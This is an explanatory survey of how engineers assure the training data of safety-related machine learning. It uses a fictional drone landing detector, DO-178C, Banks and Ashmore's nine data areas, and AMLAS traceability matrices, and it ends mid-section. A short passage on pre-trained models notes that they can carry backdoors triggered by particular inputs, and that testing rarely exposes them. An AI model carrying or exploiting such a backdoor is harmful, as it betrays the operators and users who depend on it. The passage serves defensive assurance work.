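# Reviews, tests and analyses for assuring the training data of safety-related machine learning

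## Training data in safety-related systems

A safety-related system is one whose failure can contribute to harm to people, property or the environment, such as an aircraft's flight controls, a car's brakes or an infusion pump. Engineers now build parts of some of these systems with machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples, called training data, instead of following rules written by a programmer. If the training data are wrong or unbalanced, the program will tend to be wrong in the same way, so anyone who argues that the system is safe also has to argue that its training data are fit for purpose.

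Engineers call the work of building and supporting such arguments assurance. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, defines it as the planned and systematic actions that provide adequate confidence and evidence that a product or process satisfies given requirements (as reproduced in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, 2022). Ordinary software has decades of this practice behind it, but training data do not. *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* (Banks and Ashmore, 2019), a short position paper from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, names nine areas in which training data need confidence, notes that some of the necessary reviews, tests and analyses were still under development, and calls for further work towards a comprehensive toolset. Regulators are also still developing their rules. The European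 Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first general rules for AI in November 2025 and had yet to respond to public comments on them in September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

### The landing detector

Banks and Ashmore apply their list to a fictional landing detector for a medium-sized unmanned aircraft. Neither the data set nor the trained network exists, and any figures given for the detector are illustrative.

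An aircraft often has to detect whether it is on the ground. The conventional device is a weight-on-wheels switch, usually a proximity switch on the undercarriage that closes an electrical circuit when the wheels take the aircraft's weight. The fictional aircraft lands on unprepared strips, where Banks and Ashmore assume that such a switch would not be feasible, so its designers combine other sensors. An inertial navigation system supplies vertical and horizontal acceleration, a laser altimeter supplies height, and an air data computer supplies airspeed. A neural network, a program made of many simple arithmetic units with adjustable weights, takes these four values and outputs In_Air, On_Approach, Landing or Landed.

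The paper does not specify how the aircraft responds to the output. If it cuts power or applies the brakes, a false "Landed" at fifty feet could destroy the aircraft and hurt anyone underneath.

Instruments on a suitable light aircraft record the data during a number of landings on various surfaces and in a range of conditions. The recorded set is small because landings are expensive and few people will land an aircraft with deliberately broken sensors. The engineers therefore use a generative tool to produce synthetic samples that resemble the recordings, and train the network on the resulting larger set. These data represent the intended use imperfectly. The light aircraft may differ from the unmanned one in weight, undercarriage and approach speed, and the synthetic samples contain any errors the generative tool introduces.

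### Learning from examples

One sample for the detector consists of the four readings at one moment together with the right answer, which is the sample's label. An imagined sample might have a height of 2 feet, an airspeed of 50 knots, a jolt of vertical acceleration, and the label Landing. The network starts with arbitrary weights. For each sample it computes a probability for each of the four answers, and a loss function turns the mismatch between those probabilities and the label into a number. Training adjusts the weights so as to make the average loss small:

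$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

In this formula, $x_i$ is the set of readings in sample $i$, $y_i$ is its label, $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $\ell$ is the loss on a single sample, and $n$ is the number of samples. A common choice for $\ell$ is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the recorded label. The loss is then about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

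Many of the problems with training data are visible in that sum. The $y_i$ is the *recorded* label, so if someone labelled an airborne aircraft as Landed, training pushes the weights towards reproducing that mistake. A condition with no samples, such as landing on snow, adds no term. The sum then doesn't directly determine what the network does on snow, but the network will still output one of its four answers. A condition with very many samples dominates the average.

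A low loss on the training data also proves little about new landings, because a large network can fit accidental details of its examples, which is called overfitting. Developers want generalisation, meaning good performance on inputs outside the training data, and they divide their data to measure it. They use training data to set the weights and validation data to choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as network size that they pick themselves. Since they keep whatever scores well on the validation data, that score comes to overstate the model's performance, so they hold back test data to judge the finished model. Test data become verification data when people independent of the developers hold them and the results serve as safety evidence. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, call this the certification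 set and want a quality or certification team to hide it from the developers.

Writers differ on what the test set should contain. Durand and colleagues want the training, validation and test sets to come from one distribution that matches the conditions of use; they add rare corner cases to the test set but weight them by how often they occur in operation. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, also allow samples that verifiers choose to demonstrate a particular point and that would be out of place in training data. For an aircraft landing system, an error rate of 1% on test landings that mirror real operation estimates the error rate in service. If the verifiers have included many landings in gusty crosswinds, the same 1% measures performance on hard cases, and the results must be reweighted to estimate the error rate in ordinary flying.

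The word "validation" can mislead people who move between machine learning and software engineering. Ashmore and colleagues point out that machine-learning developers use it for their own frequent evaluations during training, while software engineers use it for an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs.

### How engineers assure ordinary software

RTCA, an American standards organisation, and its European counterpart EUROCAE finished the standard DO-178C in 2011; the first edition dates from 1982. The standard assigns software to a level, from A (the highest) to E, according to the worst effect its misbehaviour could have on the aircraft. Higher levels have more objectives, which developers must show they have met. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, counted 66 objectives for Level A and 28 for Level D in the previous edition,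 DO-178B.

Developers write requirements in layers, starting with the system requirement. For the landing detector, this is to detect landing on an unprepared strip. High-level requirements then specify what the software must do, which here is to use the four readings to classify the landing status as one of the four answers. Low-level requirements specify how the software must do it, often in pseudo-code or formulae, with enough detail for a programmer to write the code without guessing. For a weight-on-wheels switch, a low-level requirement might be to set the status to Landed once the switch has stayed closed for ten consecutive readings. A tester can quickly check whether the code does this.

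Each layer has its own checks. In *Explicate ’78* (2018), C. Michael Holloway and Patrick Graydon of NASA reconstructed the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. They found that at Level D, the high-level requirements must comply with the system requirements, trace back to them, and be accurate and consistent. Level C adds that the high-level requirements must be verifiable and conform to standards, and that their algorithms must be accurate. It also introduces objectives for low-level requirements. At Level B, someone independent of the development team must establish many of these points. As Durand and colleagues describe it, traceability also links each requirement to the code that implements it, the tests of that code and their results. Engineers can then show that the code meets every requirement and contains nothing extra.

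The neural network breaks this chain at the low-level requirements, because nobody can write the equivalent of the ten-readings rule for it. If somebody could, the network would probably be unnecessary. Its behaviour comes largely from the training data, so Banks and Ashmore treat that data as an abstract form of low-level requirement, and the checks have to move to the data too.

### Reviews, analyses and tests

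DO-178C sorts its checks into reviews, analyses and tests. Section 6.3 of the standard covers reviews and analyses of requirements, architecture and code, and section 6.4 covers testing with both normal and abnormal inputs, according to the list of contents in the US Federal Aviation Administration's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014). AdaCore, a vendor of programming tools, explains that a review gives a qualitative assessment of correctness, while an analysis gives repeatable evidence of it. All three kinds of check can be applied to data, though the fit is imperfect.

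In a review, people inspect the data against criteria. For the landing detector, a pilot and an engineer might watch video of fifty landings and check whether the label changes from On_Approach to Landing at the point given in the written definition. Reviewers can notice faults that nobody thought to write an automated check for. But they also tire and disagree, and no team will inspect a million synthetic samples one by one.

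An analysis is a repeatable calculation or piece of reasoning about the data. For example, an engineer might count the landings for every combination of surface and wind strength. Repeating the count on the same data gives the same table, but someone still has to judge whether four landings on wet gravel are enough.

A test executes something and ends in a pass or a fail. Tests of ordinary software execute the code, and *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) explains that testers derive the test cases from the requirements without looking at the code's internal structure. Data cannot be executed, so a test of data uses either a script or the trained network. The script checks the file and fails it if, for example, a recorded height lies outside the altimeter's range. The network is tried on landings held back from training, with a limit on the number of errors.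 This trial tests the data only indirectly. The network may fail because of the data, its own structure or the training settings, and it may pass despite a fault in the training data if the held-back landings share that fault.

An analysis can easily become a test. Counting landings becomes a test as soon as someone sets a minimum of thirty for each combination. The choice of thirty then needs a justification, because a great deal depends on it.

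### From operating conditions to a safety argument

Even a simple count of landings requires a list of the conditions to count. This list is the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. Durand and colleagues ask for an exhaustive list with the expected proportion of each condition, and for autonomous aircraft they mention location, weather, time of day and runway type. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) describes EASA guidelines under which the machine-learning component has its own ODD, which is used to manage the data. For the landing detector, the ODD might include grass, gravel and packed earth, wet or dry, with crosswinds up to 15 knots. The proportions matter because a data set with equal numbers of wet and dry landings covers both conditions but misrepresents a strip that is wet one day in ten.

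A data requirement is a checkable statement of what a data set must contain or how good it must be, such as "the verification data contain at least 40 recorded landings on wet grass" or "no more than one label in 500 disagrees with the video". "The data are representative" is not a data requirement until someone specifies a measure and a limit, because without them no data set could clearly fail it. In *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), which describes a machine-learning system for runway signs, the developers wrote data requirements alongside the system and component requirements, and peers reviewed them.

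Results of checks become useful for safety when they enter an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Holloway and Graydon divide such an argument into a conclusion, the premises and evidence that support it, the context and assumptions, and a warrant, which is the reason why the premises suffice for the conclusion. Suppose the conclusion is that the detector's training data cover wet grass adequately. The evidence is a count of 60 landings, the context is the ODD, and one assumption is that people noted "wet grass" correctly. The warrant would have to be a reason why 60 landings are enough, and people most easily leave this part out. Holloway and Graydon found that even DO-178C seldom explains why meeting a group of objectives is sufficient, so many of their warrants could only assert that it is.

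Rushby points out that regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, but the standard's objectives for software all concern correctness, and the standard gives no argument that more evidence of correctness means a lower failure rate. He still judged the older edition effective, and credited this partly to the industry's experience, slow pace of change and close oversight. Checks on training data have no such record. A long list of passed checks is weak evidence without reasons why passing them supports the safety claim, and a written safety argument may not supply those reasons. Rushby cites the independent review of the 2006 crash of a Nimrod military aircraft, which found that the aircraft's safety case was worthless.

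### Two senses of "across data sets"

Banks and Ashmore wanted a toolset for use "across a wide range of data sets", meaning that its checks should work on many kinds of data, such as camera images, sensor readings and medical records. A search for missing values is fairly general, but a search for impossible heights requires knowledge of what a height is and which altimeter measured it, and it is useless on photographs of road signs.

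The same words can also describe comparing one data set with another. An engineer may want to know whether synthetic landings have the same spread of vertical accelerations as recorded ones, or whether the training data contains copies of the test landings. A program that runs on any table of numbers may still be unable to compare two tables, while a method for comparing two sets of landings may depend entirely on the physics of landing. Comparison is especially important for the detector because its recordings come from a light aircraft, and even a flawless inspection of them alone could not show how much the unmanned aircraft differs.

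To assure training data, we need to know which checks exist and which ones a safety argument needs but nobody can yet supply. Answering either question requires knowing whether a check works. This is difficult because when a search for wrong labels flags nothing, its output is the same whether the data set is clean or the search missed every error.

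## The claim that training data are requirements

Checks on training data need a standard, and Banks and Ashmore take theirs from DO-178C, which covers conventional aircraft software. They treat training data as low-level requirements, so they think engineers should check the data for everything that DO-178C makes them check in such requirements. They support this view with reasoning and a fictional example, but no experiment.

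### The argument

Banks and Ashmore begin with five principles of software safety that Hawkins, Habli and Kelly distilled from existing standards in 2013. Developers should identify the safety requirements of the whole system, preserve their intent while breaking them down into detail, show that the finished software meets them, deal with any hazardous behaviour the software introduces, and have as much confidence in the software as its contribution to risk requires. Banks and Ashmore think current practice in machine learning can arguably satisfy only the first and the last. Their paper concentrates on the second principle, breaking down requirements.

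Banks and Ashmore's first premise is that a learned function has no written low-level requirements. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) explain why in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*. Nobody can completely specify what counts as a pedestrian, for example, but engineers can precisely specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" and build it from radar or lidar and ordinary signal processing. Salay and Czarnecki would therefore forbid machine learning wherever a complete specification is possible, and Banks and Ashmore cite them in support of a similar view.

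The landing detector is an intermediate case. People can define "landed" fairly exactly, but nobody knows the rule for inferring a landing on rough ground from height, airspeed and two accelerations. So the premise holds for the detector too, though an engineer with a video of the landing can usually tell whether a label is right.

The second premise is that the training data, the learning algorithm and the structure of the network together determine what the network does. Banks and Ashmore set aside the construction of the algorithm because engineers can write ordinary requirements for it. For example, backpropagation, the usual procedure for calculating how to adjust each weight, is mathematics that engineers can code and check.

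From these two premises they conclude that training data can count as an abstract form of low-level requirement. A lot hangs on the word "abstract". The ten-readings rule for the weight-on-wheels switch covers every sequence of readings that could ever occur. A labelled sample covers one set of readings. Salay and Czarnecki give a definition that makes the gap visible. A specification $S$ of a function $F$ is a condition on all possible inputs $\mathcal{I}$:

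$$\forall I \in \mathcal{I}:\quad I \vDash pre_S \;\Rightarrow\; (I, F(I)) \vDash post_S$$

A specification requires that whenever an input $I$ meets the precondition, the input and the function's output together meet the postcondition. A complete specification allows exactly one output for each legal input, while a partial one may allow several. Under this definition, a training set is a very partial specification whose precondition is "$I$ is one of the recorded samples". If each of the detector's four readings could take 100 values, there would be $100^4$, or 100 million, possible inputs. A million distinct samples would fix the answer for 1% of them and allow any of the four answers for the other 99 million.

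Even for that 1%, the network may give wrong answers on some of the training samples, because training only makes the average loss small. A conventional program that contradicted one of its low-level requirements would fail verification.

The last step is to apply the checks on requirements to the data. The checks in DO-178C are meant to ensure that low-level requirements comply with the high-level requirements, conform to standards, and are accurate, consistent, verifiable, traceable, algorithmically correct and compatible with the target computer (the one that runs the software in service). Some of these checks make little sense if applied literally to a file of landings, so Banks and Ashmore look for properties of the data that would serve the same purpose. They identify nine areas, D1 to D9.

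| Area | What should be true of the data | Matching check on low-level requirements |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | They express the intent of the high-level requirements | Traceable; algorithmically correct |
| D2 | They contain no bias, such as landings almost all in calm weather | Algorithmically correct |
| D3 | They are numerous and varied enough | Compliant with high-level requirements |
| D4 | Their format and ranges are right (syntax), and so is their meaning (semantics) | Accurate and consistent; algorithmically correct |
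| D5 | They include abnormal conditions, such as a failed altimeter, as well as normal ones | Compliant with high-level requirements |
| D6 | They do not contradict one another | Accurate and consistent |
| D7 | They conform to standards | Conforming to standards |
| D8 | They are compatible with the target computer | Compatible with target computer |
| D9 | They are verifiable | Verifiable |

Banks and Ashmore discuss only the first six areas. They regard D7, D8 and D9 as unchanged from traditional software, a conclusion they reach too quickly. It is not obvious what it means for a set of landings to be compatible with a computer. It could plausibly mean that the recordings should have the same units, sampling rate and numerical precision as the readings that the aircraft's own computer will supply. They also say that D9, verifiability, may be different for machine learning, since the data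 are meant to produce general behaviour and direct verification may be impossible.

### What the table supports

Each of the seven traditional checks corresponds to at least one of the nine areas. Banks and Ashmore say this suggests the nine areas are necessary, though perhaps not sufficient.

The fact that every traditional check has a counterpart among the nine areas doesn't show that all nine are necessary. An area is necessary if data that fail it are unfit for purpose even when they pass the other eight. If D2, D5 and D6 were deleted, every check would still have a counterpart, yet nobody should accept landing data that are biased and contradictory and include no sensor failures. Only D1, D7, D8 and D9 are the sole counterpart of some check, and the three areas that the paper doesn't discuss are all among these four.

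The individual matches are also judgements, and the paper gives no reasons for them. Some are surprising. The table matches D1, expressing the intent of the high-level requirements, with traceability and algorithmic correctness. It matches compliance with those requirements to D3 and D5, even though D1 sounds like compliance.

A better case for necessity would take the areas one at a time, and the paper supplies material for it. During a very smooth landing in wet conditions, spurious reflections could make the altimeter show a large height while the accelerometers register almost nothing. The readings would look like those of an aircraft in flight, but the correct label would be Landing. Reviewers would find nothing wrong with the file format or the label, and the data set might be large and varied, but nearly identical readings would still have two different labels. A review against D6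 would find this problem, which reviews against the other areas could miss. Banks and Ashmore suggest that adding another sensor may solve the problem, since relabelling would not separate the two cases.

They admit that the list may be incomplete. They also name several "meta-considerations", so called because they add to confidence in the design without directly concerning performance: the source of the data, its control, the extent of pre-processing, and forensic auditability, which would let investigators reconstruct after an accident what the network had learned from. But the source probably does bear directly on performance. If the light aircraft has a softer undercarriage than the unmanned one, it will record gentler jolts, and a network trained on them may misread a normal touchdown by the unmanned aircraft.

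A list derived from the seven checks in DO-178C can also be expected to have gaps, because those checks were designed for requirements that people write. A written requirement has no sensor noise, and nobody needs to ask whether it occurs more often than it should. The list will include faults such as noise and over-representation only if somebody thinks of them separately.

Banks and Ashmore nevertheless conclude that any assurance claim about the requirements of a safety-related learning system would have to address the nine areas "as a bare minimum", and they encourage others to test and develop them. Each area is plausible on its own, but the table alone does not show that all nine are necessary.

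### One data set, many networks

Suppose in every recorded landing the height reaches zero just as the wheels hit the ground with a jolt. Two networks train on the same recordings from different random starting weights. One depends mainly on height, the other on the jolt and the falling airspeed. Both perform equally well on held-out landings. Then the altimeter fails on the ground and reads 100 feet. The first network outputs On_Approach and the second outputs Landed, and the training data provide no basis for choosing between them.

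Alexander D'Amour and colleagues named this problem underspecification in their 2020 paper, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained groups of models that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The models in a group scored nearly the same on ordinary held-back data but differed much more in stress tests, for example on eye scans from a camera type absent from the training data.

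Low-level requirements leave a programmer nothing to guess, but one set of training data can lead to several different networks. This is a serious difficulty for the conclusion that training data can count as low-level requirements. A fair reply is that Banks and Ashmore's second premise already mentions the learning algorithm and the structure of the network, so they never claimed that data alone determine the network's behaviour. But then the low-level requirements would have to be the data, the algorithm, the structure and the random seed together, and a review of the data would cover only part of them.

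A more useful reply is to treat underspecification as a shortage of data. If the engineers add landings with a failed altimeter, as D5 asks, the network that depends on height will do badly on them, and training will push it to depend on something else. In the later paper *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), Lee, Yao and Finn train a model to produce several answers that agree on the labelled data and disagree as much as possible on unlabelled data from the new setting. They then use a few extra labels to choose between the answers. Engineers could do something similar with the detector, and record or synthesise more landings wherever the candidate networks disagree.

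New samples cannot close every gap in the training data because too many possible inputs remain uncovered. Assurance therefore requires tests of the particular network that will fly, as well as evidence about the data. If the team retrains on the same data with a new seed, the data reviews remain valid, but the test results for the old network do not automatically apply to the new one.

### Requirements on the data

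Salay and Czarnecki reject the idea that a training set can replace a specification. They argue that a training set is necessarily incomplete and isn't even guaranteed to represent the possible inputs. Their argument predates Banks and Ashmore's paper, but it is the most direct objection to the claim that data are requirements.

They also estimated how the lack of a specification affects verification and testing. They went through the methods for both in ISO 26262, the safety standard for car electronics, judged which would still apply, and weighted each by how strongly the standard recommends it. With no specification but an implementation that people can interpret, 50% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods still apply, by weight. With a specification but an implementation that nobody can interpret, the figures are 26% and 97%. They did not score the combination found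 in a typical neural network, which has neither a full specification nor an interpretable implementation. Although the figures depend on their own judgement of which methods apply, the results suggest that even a partial specification would help testers most.

Under one proposal, developers write the strongest partial specification of behaviour they can and a separate specification of the data set, against which someone then verifies the data. The data should cover the possible inputs and contain more examples where errors would be more dangerous. *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2019), which draws on interviews with data scientists, similarly concludes that training data, much like code, need specified and validated requirements.

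Partial specifications are harder to write than they look. An obvious one for the detector, "never output Landed when the height is above 50 feet", has to refer to the true height, not the altimeter reading. Banks and Ashmore want the data to include landings in which the altimeter gives 100 feet while every other sensor indicates a landing, so that the network learns to cope with a broken altimeter. A rule about the reading would forbid the answer that the network may learn from these samples. A tester can determine the true height from the video, but an on-board monitor cannot.

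The two views also treat a wrong label differently. If the samples are the requirements, then a sample that labels an airborne aircraft Landed is a requirement to report a landing in mid-air, and a network that does so complies. To call the label wrong, engineers need a standard outside the data. Banks and Ashmore would point to the high-level requirement, since D1 requires agreement with it. However, their example of such a requirement does not specify when On_Approach becomes Landing, so a reviewer could not use it to settle a dispute over a label. A written definition of each answer could settle one, as could a limit on how many labels may disagree with the video.

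Data requirements are therefore better to check against, and they belong between the high-level requirements and the data. Banks and Ashmore's analogy still explains why they are worth writing. Alexander, Ashmore and Banks (2019), in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, come close to combining the two positions. They hold that training data encode the requirements only implicitly, so stakeholders and developers cannot review those requirements directly. They also ask for a separate argument that a particular data set suits a particular behaviour.

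### Models that arrive already trained

Many developers take a model that someone else has pre-trained on a large general data set and continue training it on their own smaller one. If training data are requirements, the pre-trained model already has requirements that these developers have never read.

Alexander and colleagues expect an assurance argument to discuss the pre-trained network and the possibility that it brings in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that particular inputs trigger. The network can also bring in accidental faults. Ashmore and colleagues warn that reusing a model can transfer its failures to the new task, and they list ensuring that existing models are free from faults as an open challenge. Inspecting the developer's own data will not reveal how the earlier data affected the network, and traits can even pass between models through data that show no sign of them.

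One response is to apply the same demands to pre-training data. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which sets out a catalogue for auditors of machine-learning applications, explicitly covers these data in its rules on documenting how data arose, checking their processing and showing that they are representative. This approach is consistent, but the developer may be unable to comply because the supplier of a pre-trained model may not release its data.

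The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, asks for less in its revised objectives for autonomous systems. It expects developers to justify any pre-trained model explicitly and suggests that they obtain it from a trusted source by a route that protects it from tampering. It also allows some credit for earlier testing, in proportion to how closely that testing resembles the intended use, but concedes that running tests on a model is unlikely to expose a backdoor. A trusted source and a protected route make tampering less likely, but they provide little evidence of whether the original data were biased or mislabelled.

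The landing detector can avoid this problem because it has only four numerical inputs and so needs only a small network, which the team can train from scratch on data it controls. A system that recognises runways from camera images might need far more images than its developers could collect. They will then be unable to address some of the nine areas for the earlier data, and the safety case will have to rely more on tests of the finished model and on protections elsewhere in the system.

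### Nine areas and four properties

Ashmore and colleagues wrote a second list in the same year as the first. They want data sets to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Relevant data match the behaviour wanted in the intended setting; a set of German road signs would not be relevant to a car for British roads. Complete data are suitably distributed over that setting, including combinations of features. Balance concerns the number of examples in each class, and more generally the spread of features, considered without reference to the outside world. Accuracy covers the correctness of measurements and labels, and of the software that collects and processes them.

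Much of this overlaps with the nine areas. Relevance is close to D1, completeness to D3 and D5, and accuracy to D4. But Ashmore and colleagues treat completeness more precisely. They distinguish the inputs that a model can accept at all from those it may meet in normal operation, those it may receive when another part of the system has failed, and those an attacker may send. A fly on a camera lens belongs to normal operation and a cracked lens to failure. For the detector, a landing in gusty wind would belong to normal operation and a landing with a stuck altimeter to failure. Engineers would look for the first in weather records and the second in the design of the aircraft.

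The four properties also cover some faults that the nine areas do not explicitly include. An unmanned aircraft spends most of its time flying, so 95% of the samples from complete flights might have the label In_Air. A network that always gave that answer would be right for 95% of the samples but useless. The remedy is to count the samples in each class, which falls under balance. D2 could be stretched to include this, but Banks and Ashmore discuss bias in terms of environmental conditions. Another fault is training data that contains information the system won't legitimately have in use. For example, patient identifiers may have distinctive values for people who already have a diagnosis, and a model can learn those values instead of the signs of disease.

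The shorter list of four properties does not cover the problem with the smooth landing in the wet. The data are relevant and the label is accurate, and even a faultless altimeter might not distinguish a gentle touchdown from very low flight. Counting classes or surveying conditions would not reveal that two samples with nearly identical readings have different labels, so self-consistency needs its own entry. The list also has no counterpart to D9, although an engineer who cannot verify a data set cannot show that it has any of the other properties.

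Someone assuring the landing detector could reasonably work from the four properties plus self-consistency and verifiability. The shorter list is also better developed. Ashmore and colleagues match methods to each of its properties and name eleven open problems with data, including detecting backdoors, measuring completeness for the operational setting, and showing that synthetic data suit the real world. They found relatively few methods for accuracy, and suggest that researchers' reliance on common public data sets may have drawn attention away from how people collect and label data.

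### Who has taken up the nine areas

The idea that data encode requirements has spread more widely than the list. Ashmore and colleagues repeat it in their survey. *Sufficiency of training data*, practical guidance by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson that the University of York publishes, also includes it. Alexander and colleagues use it too, but their objectives date from January 2019, so this use is not evidence of later influence.

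People who apply a list of properties to a concrete problem tend to use the four proposed by Ashmore and colleagues. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection* adopts these four and works out specific safety requirements to satisfy them. York's AMLAS procedure for assuring machine-learning components sorts its data requirements under the same four headings.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of the nine areas, shown that any of them is unnecessary, or extended the list. This is probably partly because Ashmore moved to the shorter list within months. The claim that a safety argument must address all nine therefore still rests on the reasoning in the original paper.

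## Tracing data to requirements

The first of Banks and Ashmore's nine areas, D1, is that training data express the intent of the high-level requirements. Traceability lets engineers check this by linking each data requirement to samples that embody it, and each sample to a data requirement that justifies its inclusion. Engineers can follow the links from requirements to find conditions for which nobody has collected data, and from samples to find data that no requirement calls for.

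Traceability differs from relevance, because a sample can suit the intended setting whether or not anyone wrote a requirement for it. A landing on frosty grass may be highly relevant to the landing detector but trace to no requirement, because nobody thought of frost. If someone mistakenly wrote a requirement for landings on ships, ship landings would trace to it and still be irrelevant. Traceability also differs from provenance, the record of where a sample came from and what people did to it afterwards. A log may show that a pilot flew landing 31 on a certain day with a calibrated altimeter, but that is no reason to train on it.

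### Building the matrix

Engineers start by rewriting the ODD as parameters, each with a list of values or a numerical range. For the detector, these might be surface (grass, gravel or packed earth), wetness (wet or dry), crosswind (0 to 15 knots) and altimeter state (working or failed).

They then turn the values into data requirements. For a numerical range, they first have to choose bands. With a single crosswind band from 0 to 15 knots, for example, a data set of only calm landings would satisfy the requirement.

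Next they tag each sample with its value for every parameter. Each sample captures only a moment of a landing, so it is quicker to tag the whole landing and let its samples inherit the tags. This works for the surface, which stays the same throughout, but not for an altimeter that breaks halfway down.

Finally they set the tags against the requirements in a matrix. Suppose the team has four batches of landings:

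- Batch A is 60 recorded landings on dry grass in light wind.
- Batch B is 24 recorded landings on dry gravel with crosswinds of 10 to 15 knots.
- Batch C is 400 synthetic landings on wet grass in light wind, all with a failed altimeter.
- Batch D is 30 recorded landings on the dry paved runway at the light aircraft's home airfield, in light wind.

A part of the matrix might look like this:

| Data requirement: landings with | A | B | C | D | Total |
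|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry grass | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Wet grass | 0 | 0 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Dry gravel | 0 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Wet gravel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Crosswind of 10 to 15 knots | 0 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Failed altimeter | 0 | 0 | 400 | 0 | 400 |

The row for wet gravel is empty. The team can record landings on wet gravel, synthesise them, or remove that surface from the ODD and forbid the aircraft to land on it.

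Batch D is an orphan because it has no entry in any row. If the unmanned aircraft might divert to a paved runway, a requirement is missing and the team should write it. Otherwise, the team should probably delete the batch. Pavement may produce a sharper jolt than grass, and training would adjust the weights to fit a jolt the aircraft will never encounter.

The matrix row for wet grass lists 400 landings, but all are synthetic and have a broken altimeter, so the data contain no ordinary landing on wet grass. A matrix with one parameter per row does not show this kind of gap, and engineers need coverage measures to find it.

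### The data stage of AMLAS

York's AMLAS procedure makes data requirements part of a larger safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains it with the example of a self-driving car that must recognise stop signs.

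The third of the method's six stages covers data. Before that, engineers work out what the component must do for the car to be safe. In the example, it must detect any stop sign on the planned path in 95% of video frames once the sign is within 80 metres. Two further requirements limit false detections and position errors. The engineers translate all three into a requirement that the model have a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how well the model finds objects and how accurately it draws boxes around them. A second requirement is that the model maintain this score across a list of conditions, including four levels of rain, four of fog, and signs with up to half their area hidden. That list supplies parameters for the data requirements.

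The data stage consists of four activities. Developers first write the data requirements and a report that justifies them. They then produce development, internal test and verification data, and keep a generation log of how they did it and what they decided. Next, they check the data against the requirements and record the validation results. Finally, they fill in an argument pattern, a template for part of a safety case with blanks for the details of the system.

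The argument's main claim, that the data are sufficient, rests on the claims that the data requirements are sufficient and that the data satisfy them. The second of these divides into claims about relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy, each with its own validation results. A traceability matrix from requirements to samples can support only the second claim. If nobody wrote a requirement for frost, the matrix can be complete even though the data set has no landings in frost. Only the justification report, which depends largely on expert judgement, could then catch the omission.

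### From safety requirements to data requirements

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied all of AMLAS to SMIRK, a demonstrator that brakes a simulated car when a pedestrian is in its path. Radar detects an object, and a neural network decides from a camera image whether it is a pedestrian. They published the software, data and safety case, and kept the ODD as small as they could: single-lane country roads in clear daylight, a car travelling at up to 70 km/h, and at most one pedestrian.

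Reviewers from several organisations formally inspected the 20 data requirements, which are grouped under the four properties. They read the document separately and then compared their findings. A matrix links the data requirements to 10 of the 12 requirements on the machine-learning component. For example, it links the requirement that the component locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres to a data requirement that the box around a pedestrian in a training image be no more than 10% larger than necessary.

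Scripts generated the data in a driving simulator. They ran 616 scenarios for each of eight human figures, 4,928 in total, varying the walking speed, direction and distance. In another 100 scenarios, a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder crossed the road, and the car should not brake for these. Tagging took almost no effort because the scripts set every condition.

The generation log still has gaps when compared with the requirements. One requirement is to include pedestrians at every speed from standing still to running at 15 km/h, but the logged speeds are 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres per second. Borg and colleagues support their claim to meet this requirement with the variety of box shapes in the images, which is indirect evidence at best. The gap may be harmless, since the network processes each image separately and SMIRK avoided a collision in all three system tests with a stationary pedestrian.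 Another requirement is to include examples that reflect system failures, but the published log lists no scenarios for them.

The matrix includes 19 of the 20 data requirements. It omits the requirement that the data contain negative examples, meaning images without a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues say they included this requirement mainly to match earlier work and to forestall questions from assessors. But negative examples turned out to be the weak point. Objects appear on a simulated road only if a script puts them there, so the network was trained on very few objects that were not pedestrians. In the internal tests, it produced false detections in 0.42% of images within 80 metres, against a limit of 0.1%, and mistook cones for people more often than it did spheres.

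A second network, which rejects images unlike the training data, reduced the rate to 0.012%. But on the verification data it raised the share of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%, which was still below the limit of 7%. Borg and colleagues think it is still an open question how to write requirements for negative examples in simulated data.

Borg and colleagues' data set also shows why engineers should trace each part of a data set separately. To keep the parts independent, they put each human figure in only one part, and the child figure went into the verification data. The whole data set therefore meets the requirement to represent all types of pedestrian, but the development data contain no children. When the network alone ran on the verification data, 4,126 of the 4,255 pedestrians it missed were children. Borg and colleagues attribute this to distance, because a distant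 child takes up few pixels, and the complete recognition component did find 99.4% of children within 80 metres. But they had no network trained on children for comparison, so their results cannot separate the effect of the children's small size in the image from the effect of their absence from the development data.

### From data requirements to individual images

SMIRK's matrix stops at the data requirements. *Runway Sign Classifier* goes further and traces its data requirements to individual files. The system recognises airport signs in images from a camera on a taxiing aircraft, and its developers aimed for Level C of DO-178C. They required images from three airports, in four kinds of weather, at four times of day, and from three ranges each of distance, height and sideways offset.

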